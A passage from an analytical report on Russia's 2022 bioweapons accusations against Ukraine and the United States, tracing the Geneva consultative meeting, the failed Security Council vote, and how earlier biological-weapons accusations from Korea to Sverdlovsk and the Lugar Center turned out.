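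| Position | Number of states | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged a breach | 1 | Russia |
| Gave Russia limited support | 8 | Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Nicaragua, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe |
| Rejected the charge | 42 | EU members, Norway, Switzerland |
| Supported only the treaty and the consultation process | 12 | Chile, South Africa |
| Took no public position | 25 | Jordan, Qatar, Saudi Arabia |
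| Faced the charge | 2 | Ukraine, United States |

The 42 states that rejected the charge are not the same 42 that made national statements. Many states joined another state's statement, and the Czech Republic alone spoke for 35 members when it presented the EU's position. Zimbabwe co-sponsored the closing statement but is not on the list of participants in the advance version of the final report.

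News reports and commentary usually gave the result as 35 to 7. Lentzos accepts the figures but thinks they mislead, because readers may assume that seven other states agreed with Russia that the treaty had been broken. None of them formally alleged a breach. Seven states also joined Russia in the closing statement, where they complained about unresolved questions. Iran only supported Russia's right to request the meeting and suggested that the United States should provide clarifications. Syria, which relies on Russian protection in the Security Council, praised the professionalism of Russia's presentations and said that the accused had made no serious attempt to answer.

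A state's support for the process is also weak evidence that it supported Russia. The British ambassador, Aidan Liddle, promised to follow the procedure "fully and in good faith", though his government called the allegations unfounded (Liddle 2022, *Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Article 5 Formal Consultative Meeting*). Of the 12 states that took no side on the charge, South Africa and Chile hinted that Russia had misused Article V. Most of the 12 called for verification, which they thought would resolve questions like Russia's.

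*Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2022) concludes that the meeting left little doubt about Russia's isolation. That is clearly correct on the charge itself, but the accused had less open support than the conclusion suggests. Just under half of the states attending publicly rejected the charge, even counting Ukraine and the United States. More than half of the treaty's members did not attend, which Lentzos interprets as limited interest in dealing with compliance, as opposed to talking about it.

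Before the meeting, Lentzos and Littlewood had worried most about governments that found the evidence unconvincing but stayed silent to keep out of a fight between Washington and Moscow. Some of the 25 silent states seem to have done this. Jordan and Iraq said nothing on the public record in Geneva, but a week earlier both had joined the United States, Ukraine and six other countries in a statement praising what threat reduction partnerships do for global health. They can hardly have thought that such programmes were a cover for weapons, but a count of the Geneva statements alone would not show this.

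### China's position

China went further than most of the eight states that gave Russia limited support, but it did not say that anyone had broken the treaty. Its ambassador, Li Song, submitted a paper of remarks and attached a list of questions addressed to the United States, not to Ukraine.

As Lentzos summarises the paper, China wanted the United States to recognise Russia's concerns, set an example of compliance and make a fuller effort to answer. She calls this a deft use of implication. China also took a leading part in supporting Russia's call for further action, possibly including a complaint to the Security Council. In Cuba's earlier case against the United States, China had said only that it could not make a determination.

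China also signed a closing statement with Russia and six other governments, which the Russian Foreign Ministry published as *Joint Statement on the Results of the Consultative meeting* (2022). The eight governments said they had "not received exhaustive explanations that could completely allay the doubts" about the laboratories. They wanted experts to keep exchanging technical assessments before the review conference and called for negotiations on a binding protocol with an effective verification mechanism.

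Asking for more technical detail is reasonable, and a protocol might have provided some independent evidence in a later dispute. The standard the eight set for an answer is much harder to defend, because no explanation can completely allay a doubt if the doubter decides when it has gone. Their statement also treats "military biological activities conducted by the United States" in Ukraine as an agreed fact. The phrase does not quite allege a breach, because the treaty allows work for protective purposes, but it adopts Russia's description of the programme and leaves out the American one.

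### Why both sides could accept the report

The members adopted the final report by consensus on 9 September, which was possible because it contains no judgment on the laboratories. They welcomed the efforts of Russia, Ukraine and the United States to clarify their positions, and agreed that the consultation had been "fully in conformity" with the procedure laid down in 1991. The report covers everything else in one sentence: "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome of the Formal Consultative Meeting."

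The UN General Assembly's disarmament committee was just as careful in its yearly resolution on the treaty that November. It added a paragraph about the meeting. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, the paragraph simply recorded that Russia had asked for the meeting and what had happened there. The committee adopted the resolution without a vote.

The United States could accept the report because it contained no finding against the country, and many governments had rejected the charge. On 13 September Price said that the US delegation had "effectively exposed Russia's disinformation tactics". By November Ward was telling members that Washington regarded the consultation as "completed and closed" and would not engage further.

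Russia could accept the same report because the report did not clear the accused. It also confirmed that the meeting had followed the rules, which made it harder to argue that Russia had abused them. Russia treated the lack of consensus as proof that its questions were still open, and in August 2023 was still telling other members that those questions required answers. The text is consistent with both readings. In his closing statement, the head of the Russian delegation said it was necessary "to go beyond consultations" and use every instrument in the treaty, including a complaint under Article VI.

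## Why did the Security Council reject Russia's complaint under Article VI?

Russia needed nine votes in the Security Council to get an investigation, and it got two. Most of the members that explained their votes said Russia had not produced enough evidence to justify an investigation. Some also disliked Russia's plan for the investigation, because Russia would have helped to judge its own complaint.

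### What Article VI leaves out

A state that complains under Article VI must find a breach, supply "all possible evidence" and ask the Council to consider the complaint. Zanders points out a mismatch between the state's duty to "find" a breach, not merely suspect one, and the wording that the Council only "may" investigate. So a government that has honest doubts about a neighbour's laboratory and just wants someone to check it must first declare the neighbour in breach.

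Article VI sets no standard of proof. A state could submit all the evidence it has and still have very little. In 2022 Mexico wanted credible evidence, Norway looked for "probable cause" and Ghana asked for "a compelling prima facie case", meaning evidence strong enough to need an answer. These tests are sensible, but none is in the treaty, and they may not all require equally strong evidence.

BWC members have also never agreed how an investigation should work. Adedeji Ebo, the UN disarmament official, told the Council this on 27 October 2022, according to a UN summary of the meeting. If the Council investigates, it must inform BWC members of the results. But Zanders found no procedure for returning a case to them afterwards, whether or not the Council has resolved it.

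The chemical weapons treaty has an organisation in The Hague whose governing bodies must act on a complaint and can refer a particularly grave case to the Security Council. By contrast, a member of the BWC can go straight to the Council without consulting the other members, who then lose control of the case.

The BWC's negotiators had considered a stronger complaints process. An early draft of the treaty came with a companion resolution for the Council to adopt when the treaty entered into force. The resolution would have committed the Council to act on complaints, ruled out the veto and set out a procedure, but the negotiators eventually dropped it.

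### The complaint of 24 October

Russia had already raised its allegations at formal Council meetings on 11 and 18 March and 13 May 2022, and at two other sessions in March and April, according to Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council's work. The Council took no decision at any of them.

On 24 October Russia's UN ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, sent the Council's president a formal complaint. The letter and its attachments ran to 309 pages, according to *Russia’s apoplexy over biological research*, an article Zanders wrote for The Trench that November. They included all the material from Russia's press conferences and its earlier appearances at the Council. One annex repeated the questions to Ukraine and the United States and linked to Russia's Geneva papers, and the other contained a draft resolution.

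Russia proposed a commission of all 15 Council members. It would have reported to the Council, with recommendations, by 30 November, and informed BWC members of the results at their review conference, which opened on 28 November. *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance of Biological Weapons* (United Nations, 2022) adds that the Secretary-General and the BWC's support unit would have had to assist. *Russia Loses Bid for UN Probe of Ukraine, United States* (Quinn, 2022) notes that the draft contained nothing about how the commission would operate.

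Nebenzia presented the complaint on 27 October. Most of it repeated the case Russia had made in Geneva, but he also mentioned containers that Russian forces had found in the Kherson region in March and that could be used to spray biological agents. The containers, like the letter about the Turkish drone, do not show that anyone had a biological agent to spray. The British ambassador, Barbara Woodward, told the Council that Russia's Geneva material had included images copied from Wikipedia.

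Russia held two rounds of negotiations on the draft, on 26 and 31 October. Some Council members suggested that the draft specify the commission's mandate, structure and working methods, since any investigation would set a precedent. According to Security Council Report, Russia then put the draft to a vote unchanged.

Zanders suggests that Russia may have refused because longer negotiations would have made the deadline impossible to meet. But Russia had chosen the deadline itself, and Article VI does not require an investigation to finish before a review conference. Russia had also waited more than six weeks after the Geneva meeting to lodge the complaint. If it mainly wanted an investigation, it had good reason to accept a later date and a clearer mandate in exchange for votes.

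### An investigation with the accuser on it

Russia had written the terms of the investigation it was asking for. Any BWC member can send the Council a complaint, but Russia could also table a resolution because it had a seat there. The treaty doesn't give a complaining state the right to choose the investigators or set their deadline.

The commission's membership would also have been unbalanced, with seats for Russia, the accuser, and the United States, one of the accused, but none for Ukraine, the other accused state. Mexico said that no state could be "judge and jury" on a body that claimed to be independent, and that Russia should be excluded because it was a party to the war. By the "judge and jury" reasoning, the United States should not have been a member either.

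Mexico also thought 28 days was too short to set up the commission, investigate and report. It pointed to a better model, the inspection commission for Iraq that the Council created in 1999 with detailed terms of reference. That commission shows that the Council can design a serious weapons investigation when enough of its members want one.

Russia had not explained how investigators would reach the laboratories either. Nebenzia spoke on 27 October of "dispatching" a commission, which Zanders describes as the only hint of visits to Ukraine. A UN team would have needed Ukraine's permission to enter any of its recognised territory, including the areas Russia occupied. Article VI obliges members to cooperate with an investigation, so Ukraine would have been under pressure to agree. But Russian troops controlled the places where Russia claimed to have found much of its evidence. The UN had faced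 a similar problem in March 1988, when Iraq attacked its own city of Halabja with chemical weapons. Iranian forces held the area, and UN investigators could not go there.

Even with access, inspectors would have struggled to rely on what they found. Months had passed since Russian forces took the laboratories, and nobody independent had recorded who had handled the files and samples since. An inspector who found a suspicious vial would have had no good way to tell whether a Ukrainian scientist or a Russian soldier had put it there. Ukraine told the Council that it had repeatedly asked Russia about the location and condition of the biological materials from the occupied laboratories and had received no answer.

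Despite these problems, a neutral team could still have investigated usefully, although Russia's draft did not describe one. Such a team could have compared the documents with the originals held in Kyiv and Washington, interviewed scientists and visited laboratories in areas that Ukraine controlled. It might also have looked into Russia's better questions, such as those about the duplicate strains in Odesa and the destroyed files.

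### The case for investigating

Russia argued that Article VI exists for exactly this situation, because it had tried consultation and was not satisfied with the answers. UN disarmament officials had no means of investigating, so only the Council could order an independent check. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, complained that Western governments were replacing a Council decision with "their own biased national assessments".

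There is a serious argument against requiring proof before an investigation. A state can't inspect a foreign laboratory by itself, so it will rarely have proof beforehand. If the Council demands proof first, Article VI is useless to a state that suspects a well-hidden programme, and the states with the best secrecy are the safest from complaint.

China's representative, Geng Shuang, made the case more carefully, without saying that Ukraine or the United States had broken the treaty. He said that any evidence or "indications" of a compliance problem deserved full attention and a thorough reply. Russia's questions had not been fully answered in Geneva, he argued, so its request was "reasonable and legitimate and should not be blocked". He said a fair and transparent investigation could settle the concerns and strengthen the treaty's authority.

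Zanders suspects that China had another motive, because the precedent would have given it, as a permanent member of the Council, a place on every future commission of this kind, including one investigating China. That would have been an advantage, but it doesn't show why China voted as it did. The argument for investigating serious doubts would also be just as good if China had selfish reasons for making it.

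The argument is much weaker as a defence of Russia's draft. Norway, Ghana and Mexico proposed standards that fall somewhere between proof and bare suspicion. Norway had reviewed the documents and concluded that they pointed towards peaceful cooperation. Russia had also stopped treating the matter as a suspicion. After the vote, Polyanskiy promised to establish the facts about "the violations by the United States and Ukraine", although the commission was supposed to investigate whether there had been any.

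### Why Russia dismissed the confidence-building reports

Russia needed to explain why UN officials had seen no sign of a weapons programme. On 18 March 2022 Nebenzia argued that the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs relied on Ukraine's confidence-building reports and could not check them. At the Council's meeting on 27 October, he mocked the office's ability to gather information.

He was right that nobody had checked the reports, and a government with a secret weapons programme would leave it out of them. The reports are therefore fairly weak evidence of innocence, though they aren't evidence of guilt.

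Russia was also inconsistent about the value of such reports. In Geneva it had complained that the American reports left out work abroad, but in New York it treated the contents of Ukraine's reports as worthless. If other states did the same, a government would gain nothing from reporting its work and could still be faulted for omissions. Brazil instead asked members to share as much as possible about relevant research until they agreed on a binding system of verification.

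### Why ten states abstained

The Council voted on Russia's draft resolution on 2 November 2022. According to the official record, the UN Security Council's *Threats to international peace and security* (2022), China and Russia voted for it, and France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. All ten elected members abstained. Because a resolution needs nine votes in favour, their abstentions had the same effect as votes against.

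Zanders reports that the ten had agreed on this beforehand to avoid showing their divisions. Their explanations were quite different.

Norway thought Russia's case was weak and worried about the precedent. In *SC*, the published text of her statement for Norway, Trine Heimerback (2022) said the documents consisted mostly of Russia's own assertions and interpretations. She objected that Russia had "taken the pen" and written the resolution about its own complaint. She said Norway abstained to protect future requests made in good faith.

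Mexico was more open to using Article VI. It said that the lack of a precedent was no reason to dismiss Russia's request, but that the treaty's condition on evidence "has not been met". It thought the coming review conference was the best place to consider Russia's points and to start work on real verification.

India's *UNSC resolution invoking Article VI of the BWC* (2022) does not judge the evidence. It says that the parties should deal with such matters through consultation and cooperation, supports protecting peaceful biological work under Article X, and calls for a legally binding protocol with verification that would apply equally to everyone. A government could hold all these views whether or not it believed Russia.

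Only three Council members voted against Russia's proposal, and ten abstained. Lentzos writes that members did not find the evidence convincing and voted against the proposal, which is fair as a short summary. By my count of the explanations, six of the ten abstaining states said or clearly implied that the evidence was too weak: Albania, Brazil, Ghana, Ireland, Mexico and Norway. The United Arab Emirates wanted broader agreement on when and how to use Article VI. Kenya said that credible allegations deserved an impartial investigation but did not say whether Russia's were credible, and Gabon gave no explanation that day.

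Russia might have won a few more votes with a better draft. Gabon had called for an independent inquiry on 27 October, and Security Council Report thought Ghana and Kenya were also open to an investigation. Those three would have given Russia five votes. Albania, Ireland and Norway had rejected the evidence outright, so Russia could have reached the required nine only by also winning over Brazil, India, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates, which was very unlikely without better evidence.

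### Was it a veto?

Lawyers and diplomats disagree about whether this vote was procedural or substantive. Under Article 27 of the UN Charter, both kinds of decision need nine votes, but a single permanent member can veto only a substantive one.

Zanders thinks the vote was procedural. The president of the Council announced that the draft had failed "to obtain the required number of votes", without the standard veto wording about the negative vote of a permanent member. Zanders also argues that the draft only set up a commission and named its members, and that Russia's letter had asked the Council to consider the draft, not the complaint itself. Diplomats from several elected members agreed with him, but at least one permanent member told him its lawyers considered the matter substantive.

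The substantive reading looks more likely, though the Council never had to choose. Lawyers generally treat a Council decision to investigate a dispute as substantive. The president's wording doesn't settle the question. Security Council Report explained before the vote that a permanent member's vote against a draft is not a veto if the draft gets fewer than nine votes in favour, so the president would have had reason to use the same words in either case. The argument from Russia's letter is not strong either, because Nebenzia told the Council on 27 October that he had called the meeting to consider the complaint.

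Whether a decision to investigate counts as procedural could determine what happens to the next complaint. Suppose a state accuses China of a breach and has good evidence, and ten Council members vote to investigate while China votes against. The investigation goes ahead if the decision is procedural, but China's vote blocks it if the decision is substantive. By long practice, permanent members can also veto the decision on whether a matter is procedural, so treating the investigation as procedural would probably help only if none of them objected.

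Another Charter rule might help, because it requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on measures for settling it peacefully, and an investigation into a BWC complaint would normally be such a measure. The Council has ignored this rule for decades. Russia and the United States both voted on 2 November, and the official record contains no objection. Even if the United States had abstained, France or Britain could have vetoed a substantive resolution on its behalf.

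Zanders thinks that after an unsuccessful consultative meeting, Council members will now expect substantial new evidence. He also wants BWC members to bar complaints based on material that another formal body has already found inconclusive or insufficient. The record gives some support to his first point. Norway noted that it had heard the same accusations in September, and France noted that Russia admitted having nothing new. But no member proposed a general rule, and an accused state could abuse a strict one by blocking any finding against it at a consultative meeting, calling the evidence inconclusive and then arguing that nobody may take it to the Council.

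### Could a true complaint have succeeded?

The outcome somewhat supports the view that the system worked. Elected members from Africa, Asia, Europe and Latin America declined to back a weak complaint, so the United States did not need its veto. Several of them also defended the right to complain, which should make it easier for another state with better evidence to use Article VI.

The Council rejected Russia's draft resolution without investigating the charge. It spent about two hours on the complaint over two meetings, and members relied on their own reviews and on what they had heard in Geneva. They had enough information to decide that Russia had not justified an investigation, but they could not independently establish that Ukraine and the United States had complied.

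The vote on Russia's draft doesn't prove that the Council cannot examine any complaint against a permanent member, since the draft never came close to nine votes and the Council did debate the charge. But a permanent member could probably block an investigation even if the complaint against it were strong. On 27 October the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, said that Russia had long maintained a biological weapons programme of its own. If the United States took that charge to the Council with excellent evidence, Russia could vote against an investigation, and on the more likely reading of the Charter its vote would be enough to block it.

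Norway defended the Secretary-General's Mechanism in its statement. The Mechanism is not subject to the veto, but it covers only the alleged use of weapons, so it could not have examined Russia's charge about laboratories in Ukraine or an American charge about laboratories in Russia.

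## How have earlier accusations about biological weapons turned out?

Later evidence has confirmed only one of six well-known accusations. As the United States had suspected, the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme throughout its membership of the BWC. The evidence is now strongly against four of the other accusations, two of which the United States made. Nobody has produced good evidence for the sixth, Russia's charge against a laboratory in Georgia.

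| Accusation | Accuser | Main evidence emerged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germ warfare in Korea, 1952 | China, North Korea, Soviet Union | 1998 | Almost certainly false |
| Anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk, 1980 | United States | 1992 | True |
| "Yellow rain" in Laos and Cambodia, 1981 | United States | 1982–1986 | Very probably a mistake |
| AIDS as a US Army product, 1983 | Soviet Union | 1992 | Knowingly false |
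| Mobile laboratories in Iraq, 2003 | United States | 2004 | False |
| Weapons work at Georgia's Lugar Center, 2013 onwards | Russia | 2018 | Unsupported |

Six famous cases can't show how often accusations are false in general, but they do show how people have got them wrong.

### Germ warfare in Korea

On 21 February 1952 Mao Zedong told Stalin by telegram that the Americans had attacked North Korea with germs eight times in three weeks. China and North Korea soon made the charge public, and the Soviet Union spread it around the world. North Korea had already made a smaller charge about the winter of 1950–51, according to Leitenberg (2019), an arms control specialist at the University of Maryland.

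The accusers displayed insects and published confessions by captured American airmen, who retracted them after their release. A commission of foreign scientists, led by the British biochemist Joseph Needham, visited in the summer of 1952 and accepted the charge. The suspicion was not absurd, since Japan had used biological weapons in China and the United States had shielded the Japanese officers responsible.

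The United States denied the charge and asked the Red Cross to investigate. Weathersby's *Deceiving the Deceivers* describes how the Soviet deputy foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had his staff look for legal grounds on which North Korea could refuse an investigation. In July the Soviet Union vetoed an American proposal in the Security Council for a Red Cross investigation.

The main evidence against the charge came out 46 years later, in January 1998, when the Japanese newspaper *Sankei Shimbun* published excerpts from twelve Soviet documents, nearly all from the months after Stalin's death in 1953. In one, the Soviet ambassador to North Korea says Soviet advisers helped create false plague areas and stage burials before foreign visitors came. In another, an adviser describes setting off explosions near a delegation to frighten it away. In May 1953 the new Soviet leaders told Mao that the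 accusations were untrue, and Mao blamed reports from his commanders.

Weathersby thinks the charge may have started as an honest mistake by Chinese officers who saw disease spreading while American planes flew overhead. Mao denounced the United States, apparently before the laboratory tests were complete, and seems to have kept making the accusation after he learned that the reports were wrong.

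Someone copied the documents by hand in a Moscow archive, and no photocopies exist. Lavrenty Beria, the security chief, had collected much of the testimony to use against a rival, and his service was experienced at obtaining false statements. *Twelve Newly Released Soviet-era 'Documents'*, a critical reply, objects that the source is unidentified and stresses the power struggle. In *Comment on Milton Leitenberg's article*, Endicott and Hagerman point out that Leitenberg himself eventually accepted that some questions were still open.

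These are good reasons for caution about any single document. But the Soviet leaders also acted on the testimony. They dropped a major propaganda campaign and insulted their most important ally, which they had little reason to do if the charge was true. *China's False Allegations of the Use of Biological Weapons* (Leitenberg, 2016) reproduces two further documents that support the authenticity of the first twelve. It also draws on a memoir by Wu Zhili, who ran the health division of the Chinese forces in Korea and calls the whole affair a "false alarm".

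### Blaming the US Army for AIDS

The Soviet Union made a charge in the 1980s that its own intelligence service knew to be false. In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in Delhi, printed an anonymous letter, supposedly from an American scientist, which claimed that the US military had created AIDS at Fort Detrick in Maryland. The story was invented, but the Army had developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick until 1969.

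A Soviet weekly revived the claim in October 1985, citing the Indian newspaper as its source. The following year Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, put the claim in scientific terms, arguing that researchers had spliced two existing viruses together and tested the result on prisoners. Newspapers in dozens of countries repeated the story.

Biologists could see early on that Segal's account was wrong, because the virus did not look like a combination of the two he named. Later research traced it to a chimpanzee virus that had infected people by the early twentieth century, long before anyone could splice genes. Soviet scientists publicly disowned the story in 1987, when it was hindering cooperation with the Americans on AIDS. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, then head of Russia's foreign intelligence service, acknowledged that Soviet intelligence had been behind the campaign. In a 1985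 message later found in Bulgarian archives, the KGB told its Bulgarian partners what it wanted people to believe.

Historians still disagree about how much the East German secret police contributed and whether Segal was following instructions or simply believed his theory. Neither question affects whether the charge was true.

### Yellow rain

The American charge of September 1981 seemed to have much better evidence behind it. The secretary of state, Alexander Haig, said that the Soviet Union and its allies were using trichothecenes, which are poisons made by moulds, in Laos and Cambodia. Two US government reports listed some 400 alleged attacks. Refugees described a yellow substance that fell like rain, and some handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. A University of Minnesota laboratory reported finding the poisons in samples from the sites and from people who said they had been attacked.

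None of this held up well when checked. Meselson and Robinson (2008) recount in *The Yellow Rain Affair* that in January 1982 a scientist at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, examined a sample under a microscope and saw that it was mostly pollen. Laboratories in several countries examined at least 100 samples and got the same result. American officials then suggested that the Soviets had added pollen to help the poison lodge in people's lungs. But the pollen came from plants common in South-East Asia, the mixture varied between spots on a single leaf, and the grains that researchers tested were hollow, as pollen grains are after bees digest them.

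In March 1984 Meselson and two bee specialists watched a huge swarm of bees in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots of feces over an acre or more within minutes. In 1976 Chinese villagers had feared that similar showers were poison, and a year later scientists from Nanjing had published the explanation that they were bee feces.

The laboratory results were no more reliable. The US Army's own chemical laboratory found no trichothecenes in 251 environmental samples. The Minnesota laboratory had worked with large amounts of the same poisons, so it might have contaminated its samples. A 1987 internal report by US military medical intelligence found that 24 of 146 people in the comparison group had also tested positive.

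A team from the Defense and State Departments spent three years in Thailand re-interviewing witnesses. One man had said he saw attacks, but when the team asked how he could have been there, he said he had heard about them from others. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information on Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support a conclusion. The government never announced this, and Meselson and Robinson learned of it from declassified telegrams. Meselson and Robinson had been leading critics of the charge, but much of their case comes from government scientists.

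Tucker (2001), in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, is less sure that the matter is settled. Supporters of the charge asked why bees would defecate only on villages that Communist governments were attacking. Meselson and his colleagues answered that people reported attacks when American interviewers were in the camps to hear about them, which explains the pattern quite well. Tucker also says that Vietnamese and Lao forces may have used an unidentified chemical. This is hard to rule out because nobody inspected the alleged attack sites at the time, but it is a different charge from the one Haig made.

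The original error could well have been honest, but repeating the charge after the government's own team had failed to support it is harder to excuse. *Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) found that the presidential report to Congress that year still made the charge. The United States has never withdrawn it, according to *Yellow Rain in Southeast Asia* (2021), an article by ADST, an American organisation that records diplomats' memories.

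### Iraq's mobile laboratories

On 5 February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq was making biological agents in laboratories mounted on trucks and railway wagons. He presented drawings of the laboratories and cited an eyewitness, an Iraqi engineer. Iraq had hidden a real biological weapons programme from UN inspectors until 1995, which made it easy for many people to believe it was doing so again.

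The eyewitness was Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an asylum seeker in Germany whom intelligence officers knew as "Curveball". German officers had interviewed him and passed on reports, but the CIA did not question him until 2004. American military intelligence had already labelled one of the other sources Powell mentioned a fabricator. Within days of the speech, UN inspectors went to the site near Baghdad where Janabi said the trucks operated, and found a wall blocking the way the trucks would have had to drive.

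US forces obtained two suspicious trailers after the invasion, and in May 2003 the CIA announced that they were for producing biological agents. In 2004 the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons concluded instead that the trailers almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. It found no sign of a mobile weapons programme. In 2011 Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had made up his story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

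The informant lied, but many of the officials who repeated his claim seem to have believed it. How much warning they had is still disputed. A former head of the CIA's European operations says he told his superiors that Janabi was unreliable, but George Tenet, then the director, denied receiving the warning.

### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg. The Soviet authorities blamed meat from infected animals. The United States suspected a leak from a military biological site in the city and raised the matter publicly in March 1980, during the first BWC review conference.

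The American evidence was mainly intelligence about the site and second-hand accounts of the outbreak. Some early Western reports put the death toll at around a thousand, which was far too high. Anthrax also occurs naturally in livestock in the region, so the Soviet explanation was possible. In 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to the United States to defend it, and Meselson, who had been right about yellow rain, found their account plausible.

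They were wrong, though some of the doctors may not have known it. In May 1992 President Boris Yeltsin said that military work had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to the city, and its findings, published in *Science* in 1994, left little doubt that this was true. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip running south from the military site, and livestock had died further along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April 1979, shortly before people began to fall ill. Local pathologists had also kept tissue from the dead, which showed that they had breathed in the bacteria. It is still uncertain how the spores escaped, and how many.

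The leak came from a much larger programme. The Soviet Union, a depositary of the BWC, signed the treaty in 1972 and a year later set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, as a cover for developing and producing biological weapons. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments had worrying intelligence about it by the mid-1980s, but senior politicians pursued it seriously only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late 1989.

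### Inspecting each other's laboratories

Britain and the United States confronted Mikhail Gorbachev privately with Pasechnik's information, and in 1990 he invited them to visit Biopreparat sites. Negotiating the details took months, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

The visitors went to four institutes in January 1991 and still saw a good deal. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, their hosts kept them out of the plague laboratories, citing quarantine. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted to working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. In Leningrad, officials said milling machines were for grinding salt.

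The Soviet side wanted visits in return, and in December 1991 its experts toured four American sites, three of which had been part of the US weapons programme that ended in 1969. They saw derelict filling lines and old storage bunkers, and claimed that the United States had merely mothballed its capability.

Russia inherited the problem when the Soviet Union broke up that month. Yeltsin admitted the past violation in 1992, and that September the three governments agreed to allow visits to any non-military biological site. Visitors to three Russian plants in 1993 and 1994 found further signs of a weapons programme, including large-scale production lines in hardened buildings.

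The arrangement broke down over the return visits and the military sites. Russian experts visited two American plants owned by the drug company Pfizer, which was so worried about its commercial secrets that it let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. The United States had equipped one of the plants to grow anthrax and fill weapons by the end of the Second World War, but what remained clearly dated from the 1940s. In Liverpool, the Russians visited a company they suspected of making anthrax, but it had packaged anthrax vaccine for British troops.

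The governments then negotiated rules that limited visits to two days and defined each site narrowly. Russia gave only a partial account of its past work and never opened its military biological laboratories. The last step was an April 1996 letter from the Russian foreign minister, which the United States did not answer. Anger at the Pfizer visits also spread through the American drug industry and contributed to the US rejection of the BWC verification protocol in 2001.

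The visits supported Pasechnik's account of the places the inspectors reached, but did not establish whether Russia had ended the whole programme. Insisting on equal numbers of visits also drew attention away from Russia's weapons programme, because the Russians could answer each concern with one of their own.

### The Lugar Center

Russia's charges against Georgia resemble its later ones against Ukraine. The Richard Lugar Center for Public Health Research in Tbilisi is a Georgian laboratory built with American threat reduction money, and it houses a small US Army research unit. Civil.ge's *Russia Speaks against Medical Research Center in Georgia* records that in 2013 Gennady Onishchenko, the head of Russia's consumer protection agency, said the centre had offensive potential and breached the BWC. In 2016 he suggested the centre could infect mosquitoes with Zika virus. Agenda.ge's *International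 experts explore the activities of Lugar Center* (2018) reports that in autumn 2018 General Kirillov alleged that illegal experiments there had killed more than 73 people.

By then, Georgia had invited all BWC members to visit. The visit took place on 14 and 15 November 2018. Georgia and Germany's *Building Confidence through Transparency* (2018) gives the official account. Nineteen experts and diplomats came from 17 countries, including Cameroon, Chile, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Malaysia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Three observers joined them, but no Russians took part.

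The visitors saw every part of the site, including the rooms that the American unit used. They could interview staff and ask for documents, and four of them spent three hours inside the high-containment laboratory. One of the observers wrote an independent report. But Lentzos (2018) notes in *Transparency visit to the Lugar Center, Georgia* that the visitors had escorts everywhere and could not bring cameras, though they could ask the hosts to take photographs. The hosts also had months to prepare.

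The team concluded that the centre had been very open and that nothing they saw was inconsistent with peaceful purposes. The laboratory space, staff and types of pathogen matched the information in Georgia's confidence-building reports. Lentzos called the visit exemplary, although most of the team were surprised to find cameras waiting for their bus. The Georgian deputy foreign minister told the press that the visit was a way to counter false propaganda, which probably made it look less neutral.

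This is decent evidence about what the centre was doing in 2018, but weaker evidence about earlier years, and the team's report does not discuss the alleged deaths. Georgia and Germany themselves said such visits are no substitute for verification. When they presented the results to BWC members in December, five states commented, including Russia and China. The discussion covered the lack of a robust method, the risk of politically motivated conclusions and whether visitors should take samples.

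Zanders writes that Russia has continued to target Georgia's efforts at openness, and that it included Georgia in its accusations about American-funded laboratories after invading Ukraine in 2022. A government that wanted to know whether the accusations against Georgia were true could have sent an expert to Tbilisi or asked for a second visit with sampling.

### Telling a true charge from a false one

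The amount of evidence available at the time did not reliably show which accusations were true. The accusers in Korea had confessions, insects and a scientific commission. The yellow rain accusation was supported by hundreds of reported attacks and positive laboratory tests. The Sverdlovsk accusation, the only true one of the three, had less public evidence behind it in 1980 than either of the others.

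The accuser's record would not have helped much in judging an accusation either. The United States was right about Sverdlovsk, then made the yellow rain charge eighteen months later. The Soviet Union blamed the US Army for AIDS while running the largest known biological weapons programme. Every accused government denied the charge, so denials couldn't be used to tell the guilty from the innocent.

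Independent checks were more reliable. Other laboratories could not reproduce the Minnesota results, and UN inspectors found a wall blocking the route that Janabi said the trucks used. Pasechnik was also a lone defector, but British officials could question him directly and then visit the institutes he had described. In 1992 a second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, who had been deputy director of Biopreparat, confirmed that Soviet officials had deceived the visitors.

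How each side reacts to a proposed check is useful but imperfect evidence. China and North Korea avoided a Red Cross investigation of an attack they said was happening on their own side of the front, which should have made other governments suspicious. But the United States sponsored a UN inquiry into chemical warfare in South-East Asia and was still very probably wrong about yellow rain. Two of the accused, Laos and Vietnam, refused to cooperate with that inquiry even though the toxin charge was probably mistaken, so a refusal does not prove guilt. Locked doors and contradictory answers during a visit are stronger evidence. Inspectors encountered both in Russia in 1991, but visitors to Tbilisi in 2018 did not.

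Some officials have argued that governments can't wait for this kind of checking. Tucker quotes Douglas Feith, a Reagan administration official, as saying that the yellow rain evidence justified speaking out because lives were at risk, even if it would not have secured a conviction. Tucker suggests different standards of proof for different purposes. A government could express concern or ask for an inspection if a violation seems more likely than not, but should have something close to criminal proof before seeking punishment. He adds that any remaining doubt should come from the limits of good methods, not from careless work.

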